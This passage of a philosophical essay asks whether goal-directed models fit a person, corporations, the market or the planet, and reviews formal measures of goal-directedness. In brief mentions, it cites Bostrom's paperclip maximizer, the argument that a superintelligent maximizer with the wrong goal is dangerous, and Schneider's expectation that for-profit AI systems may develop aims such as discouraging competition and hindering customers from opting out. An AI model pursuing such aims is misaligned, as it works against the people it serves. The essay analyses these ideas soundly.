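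### Shifting goals and epicycles

Goertzel argues from ordinary experience that people's goals, which he describes as ideas they have in mind or that others set for them, explain only some of what they do. Economists have struggled to fit utility functions even to economic behaviour, and he expects them to do worse with art, science and romance. He accepts that some utility function could match anything a person does, but compares fitting one to adding epicycles. Ptolemy and other ancient astronomers assumed that planets move in circles, and they added a smaller circle to a planet's path when a single circle didn't predict its position.

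The comparison with epicycles is apt if a modeller adds a clause to the doctor's utility function each time she surprises him. But Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of planets well enough that astronomers used it for more than a thousand years. A complicated model can still be useful if it predicts new observations, and Goertzel doesn't compare the predictions of utility functions with those of any rival. Over short periods, as in Dennett's example of the phone call about dinner, models based on goals often need no such additions.

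Goertzel's point about development is harder to answer. A growing child learns to get what she wants, but she also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. A girl who collects stones at five may care mostly about her friends' opinions at fifteen, and getting better at collecting stones would not have led her there. Adults change too. In a debate published as Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel says that he began his research out of curiosity and later became more motivated by the hope of saving humanity from destroying itself. He adds that he is still very curious, so the relative weight of his two goals seems to have changed, rather than one replacing the other. An observer could represent that with a utility function whose weights change over time.

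Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, adds that an observer looking back can often identify a goal that an open-ended system was implicitly pursuing, but generally can't predict what goals it will seem to have after its next transformation. It is easy to find a goal that fits what has already happened. Once the doctor has left, her friends can say that she always wanted freedom, but if she had stayed, they could have said with equal confidence that she always wanted to be useful. To test such a claim, a friend would have had to name the goal while she was still at the hospital and predict what it would lead her to do. Still, being unable to predict her next goal doesn't show that she lacks one now, since she could pursue one clear goal after another in an order that no one could foresee.

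Goertzel still accepts that goals partly explain human intelligence, but says we understand it more richly if we also see people as self-organizing systems. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he likewise treats skill at achieving goals as one measurable aspect of an intelligence that no single number can capture. His view of people is therefore not far from the moderate optimizer view. His more radical claims are about minds far beyond the human level.

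### Transformative experience and aspiration

Two philosophers have argued that some goals can't, even in principle, be worked out from earlier ones. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but also that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because people can't know what it will be like for them until it happens, and it may also change what they care about.

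This is a problem for expected utility theory. Suppose a woman values a life without children at 6 and life as a parent at 3, but if she had a child, she would come to value these lives at 4 and 9. She should remain childless by her present values and have the child by her later ones, and the standard theory doesn't specify which utility function she should maximize. She may not even be able to justify the 3, because she has assigned it to an experience she can't yet imagine. The doctor's utilities from earlier have the same weakness, since she assigned a 10 to being a painter who sells her work, a life she had not yet lived.

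The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that the woman can treat her future values as one more thing she is uncertain about. She might ask other parents and conclude that there is a 70 per cent chance she would value parenthood at 9 and a 30 per cent chance she would value it at 2. The expected value is then 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, which is more than 6, so she should have the child. But the 6.9 comes from her possible later selves and the 6 from her present self. Pettigrew has proposed a way to combine the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves, though the person still has to decide how much weight each self deserves. Paul objects to relying mainly on other people's reports, because the woman would then be making one of the most personal decisions of her life without consulting her own point of view. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they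 want to discover who they would become.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a slower kind of change. A student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which mostly bores her now. If she already valued the music fully, she wouldn't need the class, but if she saw no value in it, she would have no reason to go. Callard argues that the student acts on a value she grasps only in part and expects to understand better later. If she took the class to impress a boyfriend, the music would instead serve something she already wanted. Callard thinks large changes of value usually come about through such gradual work rather than in a single leap.

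If the doctor spent years at evening classes before she resigned, she fits Callard's description better than Paul's. Her early interest gave her a reason to attend, and attending taught her what there was to care about in painting. Someone who knew only her values at twenty-five could not have derived her values at thirty-five.

Even so, an aspiring person behaves in many ways like someone with a goal. The music student will probably come to class, do the listening and refuse a dinner invitation that clashes with a concert, and a friend can predict all this from the student's wish to love music. But the friend can't specify the outcome in any detail, because the student can't either. Paul and Callard therefore give good reasons to doubt that one utility function, complete from the start, guides a whole life, but they don't show that goals are a poor way to predict what a person will do in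 a particular month.

### Whether open-endedness is another goal

A defender of goals can reply that people change their goals for the sake of a more general one. Perhaps the doctor always wanted respect, and turned to painting when medicine stopped providing it. Weinbaum and Veitas's argument against a universal goal doesn't apply to this reply, because respect is a particular goal that excludes many actions. Someone who wants respect should be reluctant to give up a senior post for years of obscurity, so if the doctor does so cheerfully, the explanation is probably wrong. The reply becomes empty if the general goal is as vague as "a good life". The defender therefore needs a goal general enough to cover both careers but specific enough to rule some choices out, and such a goal may exist for some people but not others.

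Another reply is that growth beyond one's present self is itself a goal. Goertzel comes close to inviting this reply in *Open-Ended Motivations*, where he calls the combination of individuation and self-transcendence the "core goal" of every open-ended intelligence and says that its other goals tend to be subgoals of these two. He uses "individuation" to mean, roughly, surviving as a robust and distinct individual, and "self-transcendence" to mean becoming something that one's present self could not have understood. He considers the core goal self-contradictory, since the more a system changes, the less it remains what it was. He handles the contradiction with paraconsistent logic, which allows a statement to be both true and false without making every other statement true. He says that "Future me is the same as past me" is such a statement for someone who is really growing.

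There may be no need for a contradiction in logic here, since people often want both security and adventure and trade one off against the other, as they do with other goals. The more serious difficulty is that the core goal predicts little. If the doctor stays at the hospital, she is maintaining herself as an individual, and if she leaves, she is transcending herself. Unless the theory specifies beforehand when one of these will outweigh the other, it can accommodate anything she does, which is the fault Goertzel finds in utility functions. Goertzel also mentions the alternative that a mind has no top-level motivation and that its motives simply form and dissolve. That version avoids the objection that it brings in a goal by another name, but it gives an observer even less to predict with.

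The theory is difficult to refute because it is not stated precisely. Goertzel says that open-ended intelligence by its nature eludes any specific attempt to formalize it, and Weinbaum and Veitas write that it "can never be spoken of clearly". Goertzel does offer a rough formalization, in which an observer identifies a chain of systems, each continuing the one before, and judges the chain's intelligence by the complexity of its environment and of its interactions with that environment. The result depends on what the observer counts as a continuation. An observer who thinks the painter continues the doctor would see one chain, while an observer who thinks she became a different person would see two.

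Veitas (2019), in *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, set out to make the idea more concrete by devising a computational model of individuation. His framework combines an actor model, in which many small programs send one another messages, with a method for moving along the links of a network, according to the announcement *PhD defense Kabir Veitas "Synthetic Cognitive Development"*. A program of this kind could show that coordinated units can emerge without a goal for the whole. Showing that people work this way would also require a prediction about people that a goal-directed model gets wrong, and none of these works offers one. The theory could still be true, and it doesn't need to make predictions to serve as a criticism of what Legg and Hutter omit, but it is not yet a rival model of human behaviour.

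### The orthogonality thesis

The two sides also disagree about how goals relate to ability. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant chemist might want to cure diseases or to poison her neighbours, and the same knowledge would serve either purpose. Chess programs provide a simple argument for the thesis. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a program tries to raise, the program will search just as thoroughly for ways to lose. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

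Weinbaum considers this a deeply flawed understanding of intelligence. Goertzel quotes him as saying that competence and goal "co-evolve and co-determine each other" and can't seriously be separated. The doctor's painting shows what he might mean. As she learned to mix colours, she began to notice shadows she had never seen before, and then to want to paint them. That wish depended on the skill she already had and was necessary for her to improve further.

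Goertzel's own main objection is that the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, which he thinks is of little interest. He points out that the laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about that. He argues that real minds grow up in particular surroundings and learn from others, so they are not random picks from all possible minds. He adds that there is no single scale of intelligence, and that some kinds of mind may suit some goals better than others. Ten years later, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he granted that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have an arbitrarily stupid value system, but held that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. His evidence is that mammals tend to be both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and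 that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do.

That evidence is weak. Nursing their young, rather than their intelligence, could explain mammals' warmth, and octopuses are clever but mostly solitary. Intelligence has also helped humans organize wars on a scale that no other mammal could manage. In his debate with Shapira, Goertzel calls the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but he also says he hasn't quite managed to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably arrive at compassionate values even from a nasty start.

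Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. This resolves much of the dispute, because the thesis is compatible with Weinbaum's observation that skills and goals develop together. To refute it, Weinbaum would have to show that skills can't later be used for different goals, but they often seem to be. A painter who learned her craft out of love for it can use it to forge old masters for money. However, the thesis doesn't help predict which goals a person will acquire, whereas Weinbaum's claim does. Someone who knows that the doctor has started evening classes can better predict what she will want in five years than someone who knows only what she wants today.

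## The case that people have goals and planetary systems do not

Someone can accept that a goal-directed model roughly fits the doctor and still deny that one fits humanity. Set out step by step, the argument for this mixed view is:

1. A person has one body, and nearly all her projects end if it dies.
2. She inherited drives, such as hunger and fear, that keep supplying the same aims whatever else she comes to want.
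3. She has one stream of action, because she can't be in two places at once.
4. Her brain settles conflicts between her aims before she acts.
5. Humanity, with its technology and markets, has no counterpart to any of these.
6. A model that roughly fits a person should therefore fail for humanity as a whole.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, though several writings contain parts of it. In his 2015 essay, Goertzel observes that people evolved as individual minds in individual bodies, sometimes struggling for resources, and asks what would motivate minds that had fused into one network. He also asks whether a global brain would have a utility function, and the essay includes Weinbaum's comparison of humanity to an embryo. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) recommends the theory of open-ended intelligence for thinking about minds very unlike human ones, such as a global brain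 emerging from the internet.

None of these remarks traces human goals to "hindbrain drives", a loose name for inherited drives that depend on old, deep parts of the brain. Goertzel also doesn't fully support the claim that people have goals. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) quote him in *OpenCog Hyperon* as saying that he often sets goals but tends to redefine or abandon them while pursuing them.

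### A body and its drives

When a swimmer holds her breath, carbon dioxide builds up in her blood. Her brainstem responds with an urge to breathe, which grows until she comes up for air, whatever she had planned. Carbon dioxide is also building up in the atmosphere. Measurements on Mauna Loa in Hawaii have risen from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to more than 420 in recent years, but a high reading doesn't make anyone feel an urge to burn less coal.

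Humanity does have something like a body, since everyone depends on the same atmosphere and oceans. Weinbaum grants this much, but in remarks that Goertzel quotes, he says that no single answer can be given about what humanity should do beyond meeting the basic conditions for its continued development, and he doubts that people would agree even on those. People therefore share a need but lack a mechanism, like the swimmer's brainstem, that reliably turns it into a motive.

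Weinbaum's comparison of humanity with an embryo gives the mixed view only limited support. An embryo usually becomes an individual, so the comparison suggests that humanity lacks goals now but doesn't show that it always will. The comparison also makes humanity's development seem more predictable than Weinbaum's own description does. Biologists can say roughly what an embryo will look like in a month, whereas he gives humanity an "indefinite gestation period".

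Lasting aims can also come from sources other than bodies and drives. AlphaZero has no bodily drives, but it pursues victory at Go because programmers gave it a reward for winning. The first two steps of the argument explain how people came to have some lasting aims, but they don't show that a system without a body can't have any. The mixed view's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that nothing else has given humanity a lasting aim.

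### One stream of action

A doctor who also paints can't be at the hospital and in her studio at the same time, so an observer who records enough of her choices between them can estimate how she weighs medicine against painting. Humanity never faces that choice, because millions of people practise medicine while others paint. Similarly, one government can subsidize coal while its neighbour taxes it, and it is hard to say what the two governments together prefer.

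A group can produce a definite outcome without sharing a goal. A defender of planetary goals might treat the amount of coal the world burns each year as humanity's choice, but an observer could also say that the sixteen players in a tug-of-war together wanted the rope a metre to the left. If a stronger player joined the team on the right, this supposed wish would change. Unlike a model with one shared goal, a model with two teams pulling in opposite directions predicts that change.

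Large groups of people can act as one when they want to. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. An observer could model his opponents as trying to win, just as she could model Kasparov, because the rules of chess gave them a goal and the vote turned thousands of opinions into one move. Humanity has no such procedure for most of what it does, and this, rather than its size, prevents it from acting as one.

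### Settling conflicts, and the mind as a society

The claim that a person's brain settles conflicts before she acts is open to doubt. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent on its own, some of which manage others. If the processes under one manager stay in conflict, that manager weakens relative to its rivals, and eventually one of them takes control. A child who is torn between building a tower and knocking it down may soon leave the blocks and look for something to eat, without any process in the child's mind having compared all three activities and chosen the best.

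People also act before they settle the conflict. *Intentions and Goals*, a section of Minsky's later book *The Emotion Machine*, describes people who, out of anger or greed, do something they are afterwards ashamed of, and then explain that they did it in spite of themselves. Goertzel adds in *Open-Ended Motivations* that one part of a person may communicate better with part of someone else than with other parts of the same person. For example, the doctor's interest in colour might interact more with her painting teacher's enthusiasm than with her own worries about her pension.

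On this view, a person and a society differ in degree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, similarly argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that larger intelligences arise from smaller ones that cooperate and learn to predict one another. Weinbaum and Veitas likewise hold that the boundary between an agent and its environment can form gradually, so a collection of parts need not become an agent at any particular moment.

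Brain surgery provides some evidence about what unifies a person's mind. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The psychologists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he said he needed the shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The goal he gave fitted his behaviour but probably hadn't caused it.

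This supports Minsky's picture, but such patients otherwise mostly live as one person. The halves of their brains still share a body and the deep structures that regulate hunger and sleep, which surgeons leave connected. A defender of the mixed view can point out that she would expect this if bodies and drives do much to keep a person's behaviour unified.

She can also accept that the difference is one of degree and reply that it is very large. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider 2024) uses the term dissolvence for the options that parts lose when they form a larger whole. Cells in an animal lose the freedom they would have as separate organisms, and people who form a community lose some of theirs. But an employee can still resign or emigrate, and a liver cell has no comparable options. By this standard a human body is highly unified and humanity is not, with firms somewhere in between.

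Humanity settles some conflicts before acting, as when governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But no institution can settle every conflict that arises. Goertzel notes that even Barack Obama, as president of the United States, had difficulty closing the prison at Guantanamo and could not have persuaded every government and corporation to slow work on advanced technology.

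### The global brain

The global brain is the idea that people and computers, connected by a worldwide network, form or will form a single thinking system. H. G. Wells imagined an early version in *World Brain* (1938), which Schneider quotes. He expected all human memory to become accessible to everyone, with copies in Peru, China, Iceland and elsewhere in case one was destroyed. The brain he described was a shared memory that people could use for any purpose.

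Later versions include more than memory. According to Goertzel and colleagues, Goertzel worked in the late 1990s on Webmind, a project to run many pattern-recognizing programs across the internet. He thought powerful systems of this kind could become the cognitive hub of a global brain, but the technology of the time proved inadequate. Such a hub might give humanity a place to settle its conflicts before it acts, which it now lacks.

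Schneider defines the global brain in more detail, as an artificial system that draws on much of the internet's content, adapts to events and has many of the abilities of a human brain, such as attention and memory. Its components include data centres, sensors and people. Schneider thinks many people already take part by sending, receiving and responding to information through their smartphones, whereas a camera watching a beach only sends it. She finds it hard to tell whether a complete global brain exists yet, but thinks one is likely within five to ten years.

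Schneider's definition allows for two kinds of global brain, which have very different implications for the mixed view. An autonomous one frames its own goals and acts on them, while a "leashed in" one is controlled by an organization. Her example of a possible global brain is the growing set of services run by Alphabet, Google's parent company. She describes the development of these services as guided by centralized goals and decisions. Those goals belong to Alphabet. A woman who edits a document in Google Docs because her office requires it contributes to Alphabet's system, but she is trying to finish her work, and her aims would be the same if the office used another program.

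An autonomous global brain would contradict the mixed view, but Schneider shows only that one might develop. She suggests that a global brain may move toward more efficient information processing, and says that this could be an explicit goal of the system, a goal of its designers, or just an underlying tendency. We can predict that a river will run downhill without attributing a goal to it. Her notion of agency is also weaker than the one people apply to each other. It covers systems that act independently, for example by defending a network against attack, and doesn't require beliefs or desires.

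The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, a colleague of Weinbaum and Veitas at the Global Brain Institute, has described the present-day market as a control system, rather like a thermostat, that works to match supply to demand. When copper runs short, for example, mines produce more of it.

It is hard to say what the market is aiming at. If its goal is to meet people's needs, the model makes bad predictions when people in need have no money. The economist Amartya Sen found that during the Ethiopian famine of 1973, some food left the stricken province of Wollo because people there could not afford it. If the goal is to satisfy whatever demand buyers can pay for, the model predicts this correctly, but so does a model of farmers, traders and buyers who each pursue their own goals. Giving the whole market a goal then provides a convenient summary but few new predictions.

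Despite his doubts about a global brain's utility function, Goertzel sometimes writes as if a group had interests of its own. In *Open-Ended Motivations* he calls a society cooperative if each member tries to keep it in a state where neither the group nor any member could do better without someone else doing worse. This treats the group as a party in addition to its members. Suppose three flatmates all prefer separate fridge shelves, but sharing would somehow be better for "the flat". To apply the definition, they would have to know what is good for the flat apart from what is good for them, and Goertzel doesn't explain how they could find out.

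### Corporations as superhuman optimizers

Corporations are a stronger example of collective goals. In 2017 the novelist Charles Stross described them as very old, slow artificial intelligences that pursue revenue the way Bostrom's imaginary machine pursues paperclips. The same year, the writer Ted Chiang compared fears of a ruthless superintelligent machine to the way companies already behave.

A corporation has rough counterparts to most of what the mixed view finds in a person. It stops existing if it runs out of money, so it always needs to stay solvent. Its aim of making a profit can outlast every employee, and its board can settle disputes between departments. It can also do things that no individual could, such as design a modern airliner, as Airbus and Boeing have both done several times. Assuming that firms seek profit also yields useful predictions. Schneider expects for-profit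 AI systems to develop intermediate goals, such as discouraging competition and making it hard for customers to opt out.

The word "superhuman" fits large groups best when they can divide the work. The 50,000 people who played Kasparov could not combine their abilities to find better moves than he did. "Optimizer" is also inexact, because managers have their own goals and may buy a rival firm mainly to run a larger one. Even so, the comparison with a person is close enough to count against any version of the mixed view on which only individuals have goals.

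This argument gives much less reason to think that planetary systems have goals. Coca-Cola and Pepsi each want the other's customers, so a sale that advances one company's goal often sets back the other's. Even if each company is excellent at optimizing for its own goal, the pair may not optimize for anything in particular. The argument would extend to the whole planet if one corporation or other organization came to control most of what people and machines do.

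### Intelligence as a planetary process

In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) propose that a planet can have intelligence. They define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge on a planetary scale, integrated into the workings of the planet's connected systems. According to the University of Rochester, where Frank works, they regard the paper as a thought experiment.

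Their definition doesn't mention goals. It requires knowledge that makes a difference to how the planet works, and a planet could meet that requirement without maximizing anything. But the paper's abstract also refers to "intelligentially steered planetary evolution" on other worlds, and steering usually implies a direction. The closest thing to a goal in their account is self-maintenance. They distinguish planets whose technology undermines the conditions it depends on from planets whose technology helps to sustain them. They call the first kind an immature technosphere and place present-day Earth in that group.

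This puts them nearer to the mixed view than their paper's title suggests. They largely agree with it about the present but disagree about what a planet could become. Walker's own article, in *Planetary Intelligence*, makes a similar point. Its opening summary is that people "need to evolve into a global collective" to solve global problems, which suggests that they do not yet form one. Walker adds that more than eight billion people will shape tomorrow's Earth by burning, building and calculating. People can shape a planet in this way without steering it, much as they can wear a path across a lawn without planning one.

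### What each side would expect to observe

In March 2021 a container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal for six days, and some shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa. A supporter of the global brain could say that world trade had found another way to reach its goal, as a commuter does when a road is closed. A defender of the mixed view would say that each company had cargo to deliver. Both would have predicted the detour, so it isn't evidence for one view over the other.

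A more revealing case would be a system that compensates for a change even though its members have no reason of their own to. When a surgeon removes one of a patient's kidneys, the other grows and does more of the work. If humanity had the goal of a stable climate in a similar sense, other countries should cut their emissions when one country's rise. The mixed view predicts that they won't unless a treaty or some other arrangement gives them a reason. It also predicts that when one country burns less coal, others may burn more, because lower demand makes it cheaper. Frank and colleagues could accept these predictions for today's Earth and still expect compensation on a planet whose technology had matured.

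Those who think the difference is one of degree would look for intermediate cases. They would expect groups to compensate more like bodies when their members communicate faster and find it harder to leave, and firms to do so more than markets. They would also expect people to behave less like single agents when communication within the brain breaks down. A defender of the mixed view could accept all of this if humanity turned out to be so little like a single agent that assigning it a goal predicted nothing beyond what its members' goals predicted.

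## How to test whether a goal model fits a system

Some utility function fits any behaviour whatever, so a good fit shows nothing by itself. Suppose an observer records for ten days whether the doctor spends the day at the hospital or in her studio. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 records she could have produced. If h* is the one she did produce, the observer can define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

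This utility function makes every choice she made optimal, but a function of the same kind could do that for any other choices. It doesn't help the observer predict day eleven, because a function that ranks the hospital highest on day eleven and one that ranks the studio highest both fit the first ten days. It is also no shorter than the record of her choices, since he has to copy all ten entries to write it down.

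### Shah's argument about coherence

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used a version of this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* to criticize an argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from money pumps and similar results. Its proponents reason that people can't expect to catch a machine much cleverer than themselves in an exploitable inconsistency, because the machine could have found and removed it first. They conclude that people should model such a machine as maximizing expected utility, and that a maximizer with the wrong goal is dangerous.

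Shah accepts that people could model the machine as maximizing a utility function but denies that it therefore has a goal in the ordinary sense. A robot that only twitches maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. Nobody can lead it through a series of trades that loses it money, yet it isn't trying to bring anything about. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about every agent, since any agent could have a utility function that ranks its actual history above all others.

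Whether a choice looks irrational depends on what counts as an outcome. The traveller who paid €15 to end up with the ticket she started with looks irrational if only that ticket and her bank balance matter. If outcomes are whole histories, she may have preferred the history with three exchanges in it. Shah grants that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is more informative about preferences over states of the world at one moment. But such preferences leave out things that people care about, such as whether they kept a promise, and he sees no reason to assume that a machine's preferences would take this form.

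Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence depends on the preferences a system actually has. The traveller's friends can ask her whether she enjoyed exchanging tickets. If she says she only wanted a holiday, she has lost €15 by her own standards, and inventing a preference for exchanges doesn't change that.

Ronny Fernandez thinks Shah's argument is sound but misses a connection between utility functions and goals. Fernandez proposes that a system's behaviour is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts it models the system as a maximizer. The twitching robot fails this test because a few lines of code that print "twitch" over and over predict its behaviour as well as a much longer program that models the world and picks whatever action best brings about those exact twitches.

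These positions are compatible. Shah shows that the existence of a utility function is no evidence of a goal, and Fernandez describes what would count as evidence. A simple utility function that predicts new behaviour isn't trivial, because its predictions could have been wrong.

The best way to predict something also depends on who is predicting. Someone who knows nothing about computers may predict her laptop's behaviour best by supposing that it wants to annoy her, while an engineer would do better with a fault report. A formal test therefore has to specify which explanations it compares.

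### Agents and devices

Most formal tests start from Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares this approach with a mechanical one. It describes a system as a "device" by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and as an "agent" by giving a goal and assuming that the system acts to achieve it.

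Some cases can be judged without calculation. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The goal description is much simpler for the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move from the position without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that part would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal description is just "it wants to win".

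For less obvious cases, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule. They begin with even odds between the two explanations and work out how probable each made the observed behaviour:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

Each explanation is an average over many specific ones, so neither can win by picking a perfect rule or goal after the fact.

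They tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. An agent wanted to reach one balloon and took the best route to it, apart from some proportion of errors. The table gives the results as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so lower numbers are better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

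| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal, 30.3 if goals can change |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

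On the straight run to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation leads by 6.85 points before rounding. It makes the behaviour about 940 times as probable as the device explanation does, which gives a 99.9 per cent probability that the triangle is an agent. The triangle that took 66 steps also counts as an agent, despite its detour, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

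The triangle that changed direction is the closest case to the doctor. The device explanation easily beats an agent explanation with one fixed goal, but an agent explanation that allows goal changes beats both by a wide margin. Orseau and colleagues penalise the agent explanation for each change. With four possible goals, a change at step 20 adds about 4.4 points to the penalty. This answers part of Goertzel's complaint about epicycles, because a model that adds a new goal for every surprise is penalised each time and will eventually lose to a simpler rule.

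An explanation can win even when a better one exists, because Bayes' rule compares only the explanations that someone has put forward. For the random walk, the device explanation won with a probability of 92 per cent, but a model that gave each of the four directions an equal chance at every step would have scored about 138.6 and beaten both explanations tested.

The experiment was a demonstration on a handful of paths, and Orseau and colleagues chose the four possible goals by hand. Their agents also make mistakes unrealistically, by occasionally moving in a random wrong direction. An average chess player who loses to a grandmaster is still trying to win, and most of her bad moves look good to her because she hasn't seen the reply. To predict those moves, an observer has to model her beliefs as well as her goal.

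*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) focuses on this link between beliefs and goals. It presents a form of Bayesian updating, called value-laden filtering, for states that combine the two. An observer may always attribute beliefs that update this way to a system with unlimited powers of thought, but only sometimes to a system with limited powers, such as a person.

The comparison becomes harder when the modeller considers every possible device instead of a few simple reactions, because one possible device is a program that contains a goal and a planner, which is effectively an agent. The device explanation can then score worse than the agent explanation by at most the penalty for the planner's added complexity. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for the computing time they need. But their framework doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so almost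 everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for complicated goals. They don't derive the factor of two, and a different factor could change the result in a close case.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure goal-directedness on a scale instead of classifying each system as an agent or a device. Under their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a system is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that assuming it pursues that function helps predict its decisions. Entropy here measures how unpredictable a choice is.

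To calculate the score, a modeller first draws up a causal model of what the system observes, what it decides and what results. She picks a utility function and considers every level of success that the system could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each level, she finds the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that she assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. She then takes whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real one, and subtracts what she would have achieved by guessing at random:

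$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \text{observations}) - \log \frac{1}{n_D} \right) \right]$$

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, π′ is one of the candidate predictions, D is a decision and n is the number of options in D.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction an 80 per cent chance, and its average log score is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ −0.72. Random guessing scores log₂ ½ = −1. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69.) A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, and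 one that chooses at random scores 0.

The cheese has to move because, if it were always on the left, a mouse that turned left out of habit would score a full bit. When the cheese changes sides, the same mouse gets it half the time and scores 0. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always runs toward it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score indicates how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident, and that a modeller can add a minus sign to distinguish the two mice.

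Multiplying every utility by the same number or adding a constant doesn't change the score, so an observer can use either of the doctor's two utility scales. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer series of choices can provide more evidence. So a high score over a career doesn't show that someone is more goal-directed than a mouse that made one perfect choice.

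When the modeller doesn't know the utility function, she can search a class of them for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. But if the class includes the trivial utility function, which rewards the system for doing exactly what it does, any system without randomness gets a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues exclude this function by choosing utility functions that depend on something other than the system's own actions, such as its position. They mention penalizing complicated functions as an alternative.

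They also prove a result that makes final goals hard to identify. Suppose that studying affects a student's career only through her exam results. Her studying will look at least as goal-directed toward the results as toward the career, even if she cares only about the career. An observer can thus detect a distant goal from the nearer effects of her studying, but can't tell from that alone whether the results are what she ultimately wants.

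Their two experiments used a grid where an agent must cross from one corner to another beside a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. In the first, they made the agents err more and more often. When agents erred 10 per cent of the time, the score was 2.4 for the reward they were built to pursue and 26.1 for the best utility function the search could find. Both scores fell to nearly zero as the errors increased, as they should. The gap between the scores is odd, because the lower one belongs to the agents' real objective. This is probably because the measure assumes that a competent agent avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, but these agents erred as often near the cliff as anywhere else. If so, people whose mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern could also score too low on goals they really have.

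In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and let the agents behave optimally. As the target grew, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. Success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal when many ways of behaving would achieve it. The score for the best utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents always headed for the nearest target squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted their behaviour well. The best-fitting goal was therefore more specific than the one the experimenters had set.

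Both experiments were small, and the measure is difficult to apply outside a simulation because the modeller has to try out different behaviours in the same environment. Nobody can rerun the doctor's life with other choices. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest deliberately changing the environment to separate real goals from things that merely accompany them, such as the blue doors in the maze example.

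### The objections of Rajcic and Søgaard

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen criticize such measures in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They first suppose that there is no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a strategy as any, so we can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it is searching or wandering. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

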